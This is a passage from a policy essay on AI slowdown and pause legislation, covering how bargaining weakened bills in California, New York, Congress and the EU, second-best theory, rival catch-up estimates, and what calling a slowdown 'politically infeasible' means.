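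The July bill narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This won over some critics. Nat Purser, in an endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases, said she had had concerns about the first draft but called the new one the strongest AI safety proposal to date, and she credited the sponsors' engagement with feedback. But the clause still targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers had nowhere to report a violation.

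On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting. It would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, the development that worries Amodei most.

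This time, bargaining narrowed the industry's proposal. In about five months, the sponsors' offer to the industry shrank from a three-year freeze on state laws about building AI to the removal of weaker ones.

The stronger version will be harder to pass for the same reason. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, and nobody had published the full text. Companies supported a federal law mainly to avoid fifty sets of rules, and a federal floor would leave most of that problem unsolved. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether the industry would accept such a floor. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever they pass.

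The outlook had not improved by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion among Fiefia and the heads of the CCIA and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The three disagreed about preemption, but none predicted a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### What the bargaining removed

The table compares each proposal with its latest form, except in the Illinois row, which compares the state's law with California's and New York's.

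| Case | Lost | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 1047 to SB 53 | Ban on dangerous releases, shutdown requirement, annual audits | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York: RAISE Act as passed to RAISE Act as amended | Ban on dangerous releases, fines of up to $30 million | Safety plans, 72-hour incident reports | Oversight office |
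| European Union: AI Act to omnibus | 12 to 16 months of high-risk duties | Enforcement over general-purpose models | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images |
| Anthropic: earlier policy to version 3.0 | Promise to pause | A published safety policy | Safety roadmaps, risk reports |
| September calls to White House Accord | Limit on pace | Outside scrutiny, in a voluntary form | Board committees |
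| Colorado: 2024 law to 2026 law | Many safety and testing requirements | Notices | Nothing comparable |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Nothing comparable | Disclosure duties | Mandatory annual audits |
| Federal: June draft to November outline | Freeze on stricter state laws | Safety plans, outside audits | Rules on AI that builds new AI |

In four cases, the part that could have stopped or delayed a model disappeared, while much of the disclosure stayed. California and New York gave up their bans on dangerous releases, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the White House Accord left out Amodei's limit on pace. Companies can publish a safety plan at little cost and may already have one, but a ban on releasing a finished model could cost them billions. They therefore have the most reason to fight the provision that a slowdown law needs.

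This is the best evidence in recent AI law for premise 2, and it partly fits Leicht's prediction about a pause coalition. The fit is only partial because governors in California and New York removed these provisions by vetoing bills or threatening to veto them, rather than the sponsors' allies trading the provisions away. The sponsors then accepted what was left.

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is an exception. A Republican and a Democrat proposed it in 2026, two years after Newsom rejected a milder ban in California. Congress has not voted on the bill.

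### Bills that would slow AI development

The proposals that would slow AI most have changed least, because no committee has yet had reason to bargain over them.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their proposed moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026. It would slow the growth of computing capacity for training new models and for running existing ones for customers. AI safety is only one of their stated reasons for it. It has not become law.

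The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September, would directly slow development of the most capable models, and its motive is plainly AI risk. Their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes "machines humans cannot control". The bill's pause would end with rules from a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would then have to approve each advanced system before its release, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. A company that broke the ban could face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

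A president could therefore prolong the pause by appointing nobody to the department, or end it within months by setting up the department quickly with lenient rules. The permanent ban would remain in either case.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

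Two bipartisan bills would allow much shorter delays. The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to others. The attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. That gap arose during drafting, the first of the eight stages at which a proposal can lose force, without anyone having to lobby for it.

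Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November. It would delay new AI releases by 30 to 60 days while the National Security Agency tested them for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Trump's executive order of 2 June already invites developers to give the government early access for up to 30 days, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The bill would make the reviews compulsory, but a company could go ahead with a release if the government missed its deadline, so an agency without enough testers would delay very little.

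Measures against data centers have done better with voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them in 2026. Texas took up a pause on grid approvals for data centers, with exemptions for some projects. Because such a pause deals with electricity supply, it would delay a center that stores family photographs as well as one that trains frontier models. An exemption could also let through the project that someone worried about AI risk would most want to stop.

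Another measure close to passing in December would slow AI development in China. Congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act that would restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that the three bills had changed very little. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to strip a milder bill from the same act, but its influence had since fallen.

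The chip bills show that Congress can adopt strict limits on something AI needs, even when one of the world's richest companies objects. But the bills' supporters were mostly trying to keep China behind the United States. Advocates of a law that slowed American companies could not use that argument and might have to rebut it.

### Counting the cases

Eight cases in the table can be compared with an earlier version or a close equivalent. Six moved away from their aim: California, New York, the European Union, Anthropic, the September calls and Colorado. Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act moved towards theirs. Counting Utah's bill, which died, seven moved away. The moratorium and the superintelligence ban have not moved, and the Texas pause has no earlier version here for comparison.

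Seven out of nine supports premise 2 less strongly than it may seem to, because nine cases give only an imprecise estimate of the share of proposals that move away from their aim. Even if the cases were independent and had been drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 40% to 97%.

These cases are the ones that journalists and campaigners noticed, often because somebody had weakened or rescued a famous proposal, so they are not a random sample. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Most of the rest failed with little attention, and some of the 131 may have passed much as their sponsors wrote them.

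The nine outcomes are also not independent. New York's governor copied California's law, Illinois added to the same model, and the federal bill was written partly to displace all three. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 therefore influenced at least four of the nine outcomes. If he had signed the bill, New York might have kept its ban on dangerous releases.

The count also depends on the starting point. The amended RAISE Act is weaker than the bill New York's legislature passed but stronger than the state's previous law, which placed no such duties on AI developers. The FRONTIER Act counts as a success only because the comparison starts with the June 2026 draft, and the bill could still fail or lose its best provisions.

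A slowdown law would also cost companies far more than any of these laws, so they would fight it harder, which makes narrowing more likely. But it would attract more public attention too, which in Peltzman's model works against the industry. Nine cases about disclosure, audits and postponed deadlines can't show which effect would be larger.

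## Whether a distorted slowdown is worse than none

Most of the provisions that politicians removed from recent AI laws could have stopped or delayed a model. Premise 3 is that a slowdown law weakened in this way would be worthless or even harmful. People who think it would be harmful usually believe that the parts of a pause depend on one another, so enacting only some of them can be worse than enacting none.

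### The theorem of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when a government cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal policy, meeting all the others may make things worse. The best remaining option, called the second best, may look nothing like the ideal.

Suppose a company makes a chemical for $20 a ton, and each ton does $30 of damage through pollution. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy 100 − *p* tons a day. The company has no competitors, so it charges too much and makes too little, even though not paying for its pollution encourages it to make more. An ideal government would break up the monopoly and tax the chemical at $30 a ton. The net benefit in the table is what the chemical is worth to customers, minus the costs of production and pollution.

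| Policy | Tons a day | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reform | 40 | $1,200 |
| Break up the monopoly only | 80 | $800 |
| Tax pollution only | 25 | $938 |
| Both reforms | 50 | $1,250 |

Both reforms together help a little, but either one alone does harm. Introducing competition without the tax doubles the pollution, and taxing the monopoly makes it cut production that was already too low. If the government can't break up the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the polluter $20 a ton, which raises production to the ideal 50 tons. Scaling back the ideal policy would not lead to this subsidy, because the ideal policy taxes the polluter.

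The theorem also doesn't show that half measures always do harm. If the pollution cost only $5 a ton, breaking up the monopoly without a tax would raise the net benefit from $2,200 to $2,800, almost all of the possible gain. The theorem therefore can't establish whether a partial step towards a worldwide pause would help or backfire. Advocates and critics both need to estimate the effects of the particular version.

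### The treaty that comes later

Leicht makes such an estimate in a part of his essay headed "Second Best Is Worst". Strictly, that is a contradiction, because the second best is the best of what is left. He means the ideal with a piece missing. Leicht argues in four steps:

1. Safety advocates need allies with other priorities, who will have more power over the details.
2. Congress passes the domestic half of the plan before the presidential primaries and leaves the treaty for later.
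3. The treaty then fails to arrive. The United States has too little goodwill among its allies and too little leverage over China to create one quickly, and a single country that stays out could attract the investment.
4. AI development starts again in that country, beyond the reach of democratic campaigns.

He thinks the loss would be large because the present situation is unusually lucky. Developers need so much computing power that governments can identify them, several private companies compete for customers, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A restarted industry might have none of these features.

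Leicht suggests a ban on exports as an example of a provision that might disappear, which looks like a poor guess given how well the chip bills were doing in Congress in December 2026. A domestic pause might well keep the export ban, the part that makes it hardest for a rival to catch up.

A domestic law could be a move towards a treaty, but the step from the second to the third treats it only as a substitute. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky imagined Congress banning training runs larger than any to date until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risks. The ban would be weakly enforced, with no international agreement and no limits on chips or algorithms. He still thought it would probably be good, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the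 next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

The hopeful view has a precedent. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and the ban gave American producers a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. But producing more aerosol sprays could not give a country a lasting military advantage, as AI might, and nine years is far too long to wait for an international agreement on AI.

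PauseAI, whose treaty Leicht criticizes, accepts part of his argument. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* predicts that lobbying will have "vaguely directional effects, rather than precise effects" and concedes that a compromise could be worse than no pause. Its examples are a national pause that lets less responsible developers elsewhere reach human-level AI first and an international pause that nobody enforces properly. The group tries to reduce these risks by being consistent and clear about what it wants.

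Clear demands are a weak remedy because they help a sympathetic senator write a good bill but don't give an unsympathetic one a reason to keep the treaty in it. PauseAI would have more influence if it also announced which pause bills it would oppose, because a sponsor who wanted its endorsement would then have something to lose.

Advocates have sometimes had this kind of influence. For example, the sponsors of the federal AI bill narrowed its preemption clause after critics objected. So Premise 4, that advocates cannot control which version arrives, is too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible for the coalition Leicht describes, which might have enough votes without the safety campaigners.

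PauseAI's longer-term plan would make a domestic law less of a substitute for a treaty and more of a step towards one. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes the group's mission as creating a "global constituency" for a pause. If voters in several countries wanted a pause at the same time, an American law would be less likely to stand alone. So far this is an ambition, and Leicht is right that campaigners have achieved much less abroad than in Washington.

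### Ideal and real restraint

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes whether a slowdown would be good if it worked perfectly from whether the available kinds of slowdown would be good in practice. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

A perfect slowdown would bind every relevant developer, start and stop for good reasons, and have no effect except delay. Even that delay could do harm, because safe superintelligence might protect people from disease, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at roughly 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks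 a slowdown could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore disagrees with advocates who would wait for something close to proof of safety.

Real slowdowns could do several kinds of harm:

- Worldwide enforcement might put AI development under a single project or a dominant military power. This is one of his main worries.
- Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries.
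- A clumsy effort might cause a backlash or polarize opinion without making AI safer.
- Capabilities might build up unused and then reach the world all at once.
- The world would face its other dangers for longer without help from advanced AI.

He also says an international pause could be hard to end. Inside one country, a company can show its technical secrets to a neutral regulator, which then approves the next model. An international body would include staff from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak. The treaty might then have to keep the pause in place or help every member catch up, including any that were cheating.

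thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, presses the worry about power further. Strict controls on AI chips would be especially dangerous when democracy is already weakening, because politicians could use them to make their own power permanent. This objection applies with most force to a long worldwide ban, and hardly at all to a national law that makes a company wait three months.

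Carlsmith still supports serious effort towards a slowdown, for four main reasons. Political will could change quickly as people see what AI does. The most advanced chips come from a few companies, which gives governments something they can control. Even a few extra years would be valuable, because he expects the first years of additional safety research to achieve the most. A campaign can also be worth running even if it will probably fail. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban.

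He also questions the assumption that countries will race whatever their rivals do. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You therefore have a reason to race if your rival is racing, but a strong reason to hold back if your rival is holding back, because racing would add 40 percentage points of risk.

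On Carlsmith's numbers, a unilateral pause also brings the risk of extinction below 50% only if the chance *q* that the rival responds by holding back is greater than one in five. The risk after the pause is 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) percent. Someone who also dreads living under the rival's rule would need *q* to be higher. Carlsmith points out that a rival that doesn't believe in the danger might race anyway.

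### Fourteen ways to go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also distinguishes the ideal date for superintelligence from what governments could actually achieve. Under the heading "Theory of second best", he lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some resemble Carlsmith's. Others include a pause that comes too early and makes people unwilling to pause again, paperwork that crowds out real safety work, and a recession that makes people more hostile to one another.

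Four of the 14 could happen even if no law passed. A campaign might draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value, lead some followers to violence, or prompt companies and officials to unite against safety researchers. People might also stop listening to warnings if one went unheeded and no catastrophe followed. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to a slowdown.

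He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list can't show that a pause would be harmful on balance. His paper also considers mainly the interests of people now alive, which favors speed. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the paper as a case for acceleration (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*), and Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring omission.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an earlier version of the backfire argument in 2023. She told advocates to compare no pause with the pause that actual governments would enact, which she expected to leave out some countries and all chip manufacturing. She predicted that the least careful researchers would move abroad or work in secret, safety researchers would have only weak models to study, and capabilities would leap when the pause ended. She thought even a worldwide pause would be harmful, because enforcing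 it could lead to permanent tyranny.

Her point about research is much weaker now. She imagined a pause that left safety researchers with only GPT-4 to study, and she thought developers could already align that model fairly well. A pause that began in late 2026 would give them far more capable models to study. Amodei argues for slowing down now largely because of that difference.

The leap she feared is called a compute overhang. If a law stops companies from training larger models while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up and becomes available all at once when the law ends. PauseAI quotes Belrose's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, it would increase 16-fold over a ten-year pause but only about 1.7-fold over a two-year pause.

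The number of chips that companies own matters more over such a short time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a leading laboratory whose total computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, it would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Whether a pause creates a dangerous overhang therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep building data centers during it.

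In Gan's model, the laboratory can also use the extra computing power safely. It normally spends half of its computing power on making models more capable. If it starts a year late with four times as much, it needs only an eighth of the new total to follow the original path at the original speed. It can use the rest for safety research or for serving customers, so the overhang is dangerous only if the laboratory uses all of it to go faster.

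### How soon a rival would catch up

Suppose the leading country stops completely and a rival has a fraction *f* of its computing power. The rival starts with equally good algorithms and improves them so that each year it can do *g* times as much with the same chips. It draws level after *T* years, when *f* × *g*ᵀ = 1. Therefore

*T* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
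|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10% | 25 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 50 months | 31 months |

The slower rate is close to a 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, in which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could need 17 to 47 months to reach the leader's current level. The faster rate is an assumption that could hold if AI systems took over much of the research, or if algorithms improved threefold and the rival doubled its computing power each year.

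Both columns could be too pessimistic about a pause. A rival with worse algorithms than the leader would start further behind, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on it with less computing power. But the rival could get the leader's latest methods through theft. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that the closest rival country is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

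One country could therefore pause for about one or two years before a rival with a tenth of its computing power caught up. Chip export controls would extend that time by reducing the rival's share of computing power. This weakens the claim that a domestic pause is worthless, but the pause would be useful only for about that long.

### Six distorted versions

A pause in only one country helps at first if researchers use the time well. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The pause becomes harmful when a rival catches up and the law still holds the leading country back, assuming the rival is more dangerous. Leicht's moratorium would be risky for that reason, since its sponsors would have promised a treaty without providing for what happens if none is reached.

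A pause that is too short is more likely to achieve nothing. The organizers of a 2023 forum debate on pausing AI couldn't find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause that thousands had requested in an open letter that year. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* explains that most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big model anyway. A pause of that length could still help if companies had to spend it on safety. In one version of Gan's scenario, devoting all computing power to safety research for seven and a half months satisfies both a limit on monthly risk and a one-year limit on delay. The main danger of a short pause is that people see nothing happen and dismiss the next warning.

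A military exemption could easily be worse than no law. Bostrom fears that it would push AI work towards weapons, reduce public oversight and make a coup easier. Governments often want such exemptions, and the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a third of the halted work moved into military programs and became more than three times as dangerous there, the total danger would rise. An increase that large is quite possible for the danger of a coup. It is less clear for accidents, because a military laboratory might have better security than a company but weaker safety research.

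A cap on computing power without limits on algorithms would lose value gradually. Suppose the computing power used for training would normally grow fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, making training 12 times as effective each year. A fixed cap would leave only the threefold improvement. If capability rises with the logarithm of training effectiveness, progress would continue at a little under half its usual speed. To stop it altogether, a regulator would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. Carlsmith suggests tightening such limits over time, but smaller training runs are harder to detect, so a regulator can't do this forever.

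The cap is therefore still a slowdown, and most of its potential for harm comes when it is lifted. Companies that had kept buying chips could suddenly use them all, with much better algorithms. Karnofsky warned that this might make progress much faster than if nobody had paused. A regulator could reduce the danger by raising the cap in steps.

A moratorium that covers only data centers would leave companies free to train models on the computers they already have. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers. Diverting all of that to research would almost double the computing power behind its next model, but normal growth would have done the same in about six months. The loophole would therefore only delay the moratorium's effect by about half a year, and the moratorium would also limit the overhang. The moratorium would do harm if the chips went to data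 centers abroad instead, so much depends on whether Congress keeps the export ban in the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Leicht doubts that even an export ban would be enough, because supply chains can move and other countries could pool the chips they already own.

A permanent pause could give up more than any other distorted slowdown. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, sees a considerable chance of an indefinite ban in practice, and he compares it with existing technology bans that may never end. Using Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for existential risk from other causes, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, which a modest gain in AI safety would offset. But a permanent ban would also give up the benefits of safe superintelligence.

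This danger conflicts with the fear that rivals will race ahead. Rivals can win only if they can evade the ban, and a ban they can evade won't keep the world without advanced AI for generations. Belrose can hold both objections because she applies them to different cases, but a critic who adds up the harms shouldn't count both in full. Judging by the catch-up times, a ban that countries can evade seems much more likely than a permanent one, unless governments build the kind of worldwide enforcement that Carlsmith and thedavidsj fear.

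Another way to distort any of these versions is to remove the safety research. Gan separates the danger of operating an AI model from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A slowdown adds months of operation, and it makes each advance safer only if researchers use those months to learn how. The simplest option on the AI Futures Project's list is a pause in which all computing power goes to customers. In Gan's model, that pause lengthens the period of danger without adding protection. In practice, governments could still use the time to prepare, and academics could study existing AI systems.

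### When a campaign is still worthwhile

Most of these versions seem to lose value before they turn harmful, so a campaign could be worth running even if it will probably produce one of them. Suppose it adds one percentage point to the chance of a good slowdown worth 100, and four points to the chance of a distorted one worth *v*. Its expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × *v*

which is positive as long as *v* is above −25. In other words, with four distorted slowdowns for every good one, the campaign pays unless a distorted slowdown does at least a quarter as much harm as a good one does good.

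Carlsmith's example happens to fall exactly on that line. The risk of extinction drops from 50% to 10% when both countries hold back, but rises to 60% when only one does and its rival wins. If the 40-point improvement is worth 100, the 10-point increase is worth −25. He made up these numbers to explain incentives, so they can't settle the question, but they show how much the answer depends on the danger a rival would add. The campaign would be worthwhile if the rival's victory added only 5 points of risk, but harmful if it added 20.

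*v* should be the average value across all the distorted versions, so a critic who describes only a disastrous law has not shown that campaigning is harmful. Suppose three of the four points go to weak laws worth 10 each, and the fourth to a disastrous one worth −60. The average is −7.5, and the campaign is still worthwhile.

The calculation is less favorable if the campaign makes something better less likely. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a moderate safety law, worth 20, by two percentage points. For the campaign to be worthwhile, the distorted slowdown can then be no worse than −15. Leicht's plan depends on such laws. He would start with transparency and whistleblower protection, build up independent auditing, and then use the findings to choose narrow further rules. He thinks a fight over a pause would endanger all of these steps.

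### If restrictions are coming anyway

These sums assume that no slowdown law would arise without the safety campaign, which is doubtful. Data centers are already unpopular with many voters, probably more because of local worries such as electricity bills than fear of superintelligence. A serious accident could also lead Congress to pass a law in a hurry.

If some restriction will pass whatever safety advocates do, the advocates mainly affect what it contains. Each percentage point of probability they shift from a distorted law to a good one is then worth 100 − *v*. That is 125 if *v* is −25, compared with 100 if the distorted law is merely useless (*v* = 0). So when some restriction will pass anyway, safety advocates have more reason to get involved the worse the distorted law would be.

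This reverses Leicht's first step. If groups with other priorities are about to write a moratorium, staying away removes the people most likely to insist on the treaty, the safety research and a rule for ending the moratorium. Leicht would answer that those people will be among the coalition's least influential members. They may also give the coalition its most frightening argument, and so make a bad law more likely to pass. Their involvement could make both a distorted law and a good one more likely. Suppose it raises the chance of a distorted law, worth −25, by four percentage points, but also shifts one point of probability from that law to a good one, worth 100. The first effect subtracts 1 and the second adds 1.25, for a net gain of 0.25.

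Advocates could also change their approach as a moratorium's chances of passing change. When it is unlikely to pass, promoting it risks creating a bad law that would not otherwise exist. Once a moratorium bill has nearly enough votes, advocates have more to gain from amending it. Those who helped write earlier bills would be better placed to do that than those who stayed out.

### Designs that fail more gently

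Some slowdown laws would still be tolerable after bargaining weakened them. The outcome Leicht fears depends on a package that splits easily into a popular domestic half and a difficult international half. A bill could link the two by starting the domestic pause only when the president certified that named rival countries had accepted equivalent limits. Without a treaty, the pause would never start, so the failure would be futile instead of harmful. Legislators could delete the condition, but they would have to do so openly, and safety advocates would then have a clear reason to withdraw their support.

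Conditional triggers have a similar advantage. Karnofsky favored company policies that include them and expected more agreement on these than on an immediate pause, because people who think the danger is distant can accept a rule that won't affect them yet. Governments could add stricter conditions later. If bargaining weakens a trigger, the pause usually comes too late or never, which is a serious loss but doesn't put a rival ahead. Voluntary triggers can be unreliable, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its own promise to pause. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might also treat company policies as sufficient and fail to regulate.

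A gradual slowdown is easier to weaken without making it useless. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which each company must reserve at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If lobbyists reduced the safety share to 10%, companies would still do twice as much safety research as in Gan's full-speed scenario, where the share is 5%. A gradual rule also avoids a sudden release at the end. But inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and companies would gain by mislabeling their work.

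A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. That protects against a pause that nobody lifts, and Carlsmith mentions such clauses as a way to stop international enforcement bodies from becoming entrenched. But opponents can then end the law by blocking renewal, which is much easier than passing a repeal. If companies have stockpiled chips, its expiry could set off the leap that Belrose described.

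A revision clause is safer if it allows changes in both directions. A slowdown law would need a way to tighten weak early limits, as the Montreal Protocol had, and a way to loosen limits when a rival was close to catching up or researchers had found better protections. A regulator could then phase the limits out over several months instead of lifting them all on one day. The power to loosen limits would attract lobbyists, so the law should specify the evidence a regulator needs before doing so.

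## What "politically infeasible" means and how well people judge it

A well-designed slowdown law still needs a government willing to pass it. Critics often doubt that any government will, and conclude that a slowdown is politically infeasible. That phrase can make at least four different claims:

1. A slowdown is impossible, whatever anyone wants.
2. It is improbable, because the people who could bring it about won't.
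3. It is improbable even if they try.
4. It is not possible yet, because something it needs doesn't exist.

Campaigners should respond differently to each kind of infeasibility. They should drop an impossible demand. If a demand is improbable only because politicians don't want it, they should campaign to change politicians' minds. A demand that would fail even if politicians tried needs a better plan, and one that isn't possible yet needs preparation.

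People also call a policy "infeasible" when they mean that its drawbacks are too great. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood distinguishes the two in *The feasibility issue*. A government can reasonably choose a policy with serious drawbacks if every alternative has worse ones, but it has no reason to consider a policy it can't carry out. President Trump's objection to a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is a claim about a drawback, and it could be true even if slowing down were easy.

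### Hard and soft constraints

Much of the philosophical debate started with *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012), which calls a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. The paper turns this into two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes in full.

The first test concerns hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which hold everywhere and never change. An action that conflicts with one of them is infeasible. The second concerns soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, which vary from case to case and only make success less likely. Given the soft constraints, the more feasible of two proposals is the one that the people concerned would be more likely to achieve if they tried.

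Without the words "if the people concerned tried", anything people were unwilling to do would wrongly count as infeasible. Southwood points out that Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't, and that he could do a chicken dance in front of his boss but won't.

But he doubts that adding those words solves the problem. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he can't bring himself to enter the water to save someone who is drowning. He would save the person if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the test. Many people find that wrong, although some philosophers accept it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects similarly that the test ignores whatever keeps people from trying.

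A second difficulty is that the test depends on what would happen if someone tried, and a loose collection of people or countries may not be capable of trying as a group. Southwood points out that each member may be able to do its part even if the members can't work together.

Hamlin adds that feasibility depends on what people know at the time. Space flight was infeasible in the early twentieth century only relative to what people knew then, because the laws of physics allowed it. Similarly, nobody can eradicate a disease that has no vaccine, but that may be a good reason to fund the search for one.

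### The four claims applied to the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI isn't impossible, though it is probably the version of a slowdown that people most often call infeasible. The two countries reached a small understanding about AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A few versions of a slowdown agreement might face something close to a hard constraint. For example, no inspector could detect every improvement to an algorithm, because a researcher can have an idea without using any chips.

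The second claim, that an agreement is improbable, looks right while Trump is president. But it is a forecast of what leaders will choose, and it doesn't show that they are unable to reach one.

To judge the third claim, we have to say who is trying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both governments seriously try to reach an agreement, and a 40% chance that they succeed if they do. The overall chance is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. A critic who gives the overall chance, 2%, and an advocate who gives the chance if both governments try, 40%, may agree about all the facts.

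Campaigners can't sign a treaty, but they can try to raise the 5%. For them, a president's reluctance is an obstacle like a shortage of money, while for the president it is his own decision. If he calls an agreement infeasible because he doesn't want one, he is describing his choice as a circumstance. Southwood warns that mistaken ideas about feasibility can excuse politicians in this way. Phelps's phobia suggests an exception, because a leader whose party would remove him for trusting a rival may be unable to try in any useful sense.

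The 40% should also cover coerced agreements. Carlsmith describes arrangements ranging from one that every country joins voluntarily to one that a single power imposes on the rest. Trade offers and sanctions could make an agreement more likely, although threats would increase the risk of war.

The fourth claim, that an agreement is not possible yet, is the most plausible. Each government would want proof that the other had slowed down, but would also want to keep its own military and commercial secrets. Hamlin calls two things "co-feasible" if people can have both at once. Intrusive inspection and secrecy are each feasible alone, but they may not be co-feasible with present inspection methods. If so, governments have a reason to pay for better methods before they need them.

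### Measuring feasibility in climate policy

Climate researchers have tried to quantify feasibility. Their computer models produce scenarios for limiting global warming, but critics complained that many ignored politics. In the 2021 paper *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, Elina Brutschin and colleagues scored the feasibility of the scenarios from the UN climate panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming.

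They chose 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional obstacles, and used past experience and earlier research to decide when each should cause concern. For institutions, they compared how fast emissions fell in each region under a scenario with projections of how well that region's governments would function, because countries with weak governments have rarely cut emissions fast.

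The study found that institutions were a major source of concern, even though most scenarios had left them out. It also found that cutting emissions early causes more disruption at first, but delay leads to larger and more lasting problems later in the century.

In 2024 Christoph Bertram and colleagues built limits of this kind into the models. This lowered the best chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50%, in the most ambitious scenarios, to between 5% and 45%, mostly because of the institutional limits. Political constraints therefore made a large difference, but the wide range shows how hard they are to measure.

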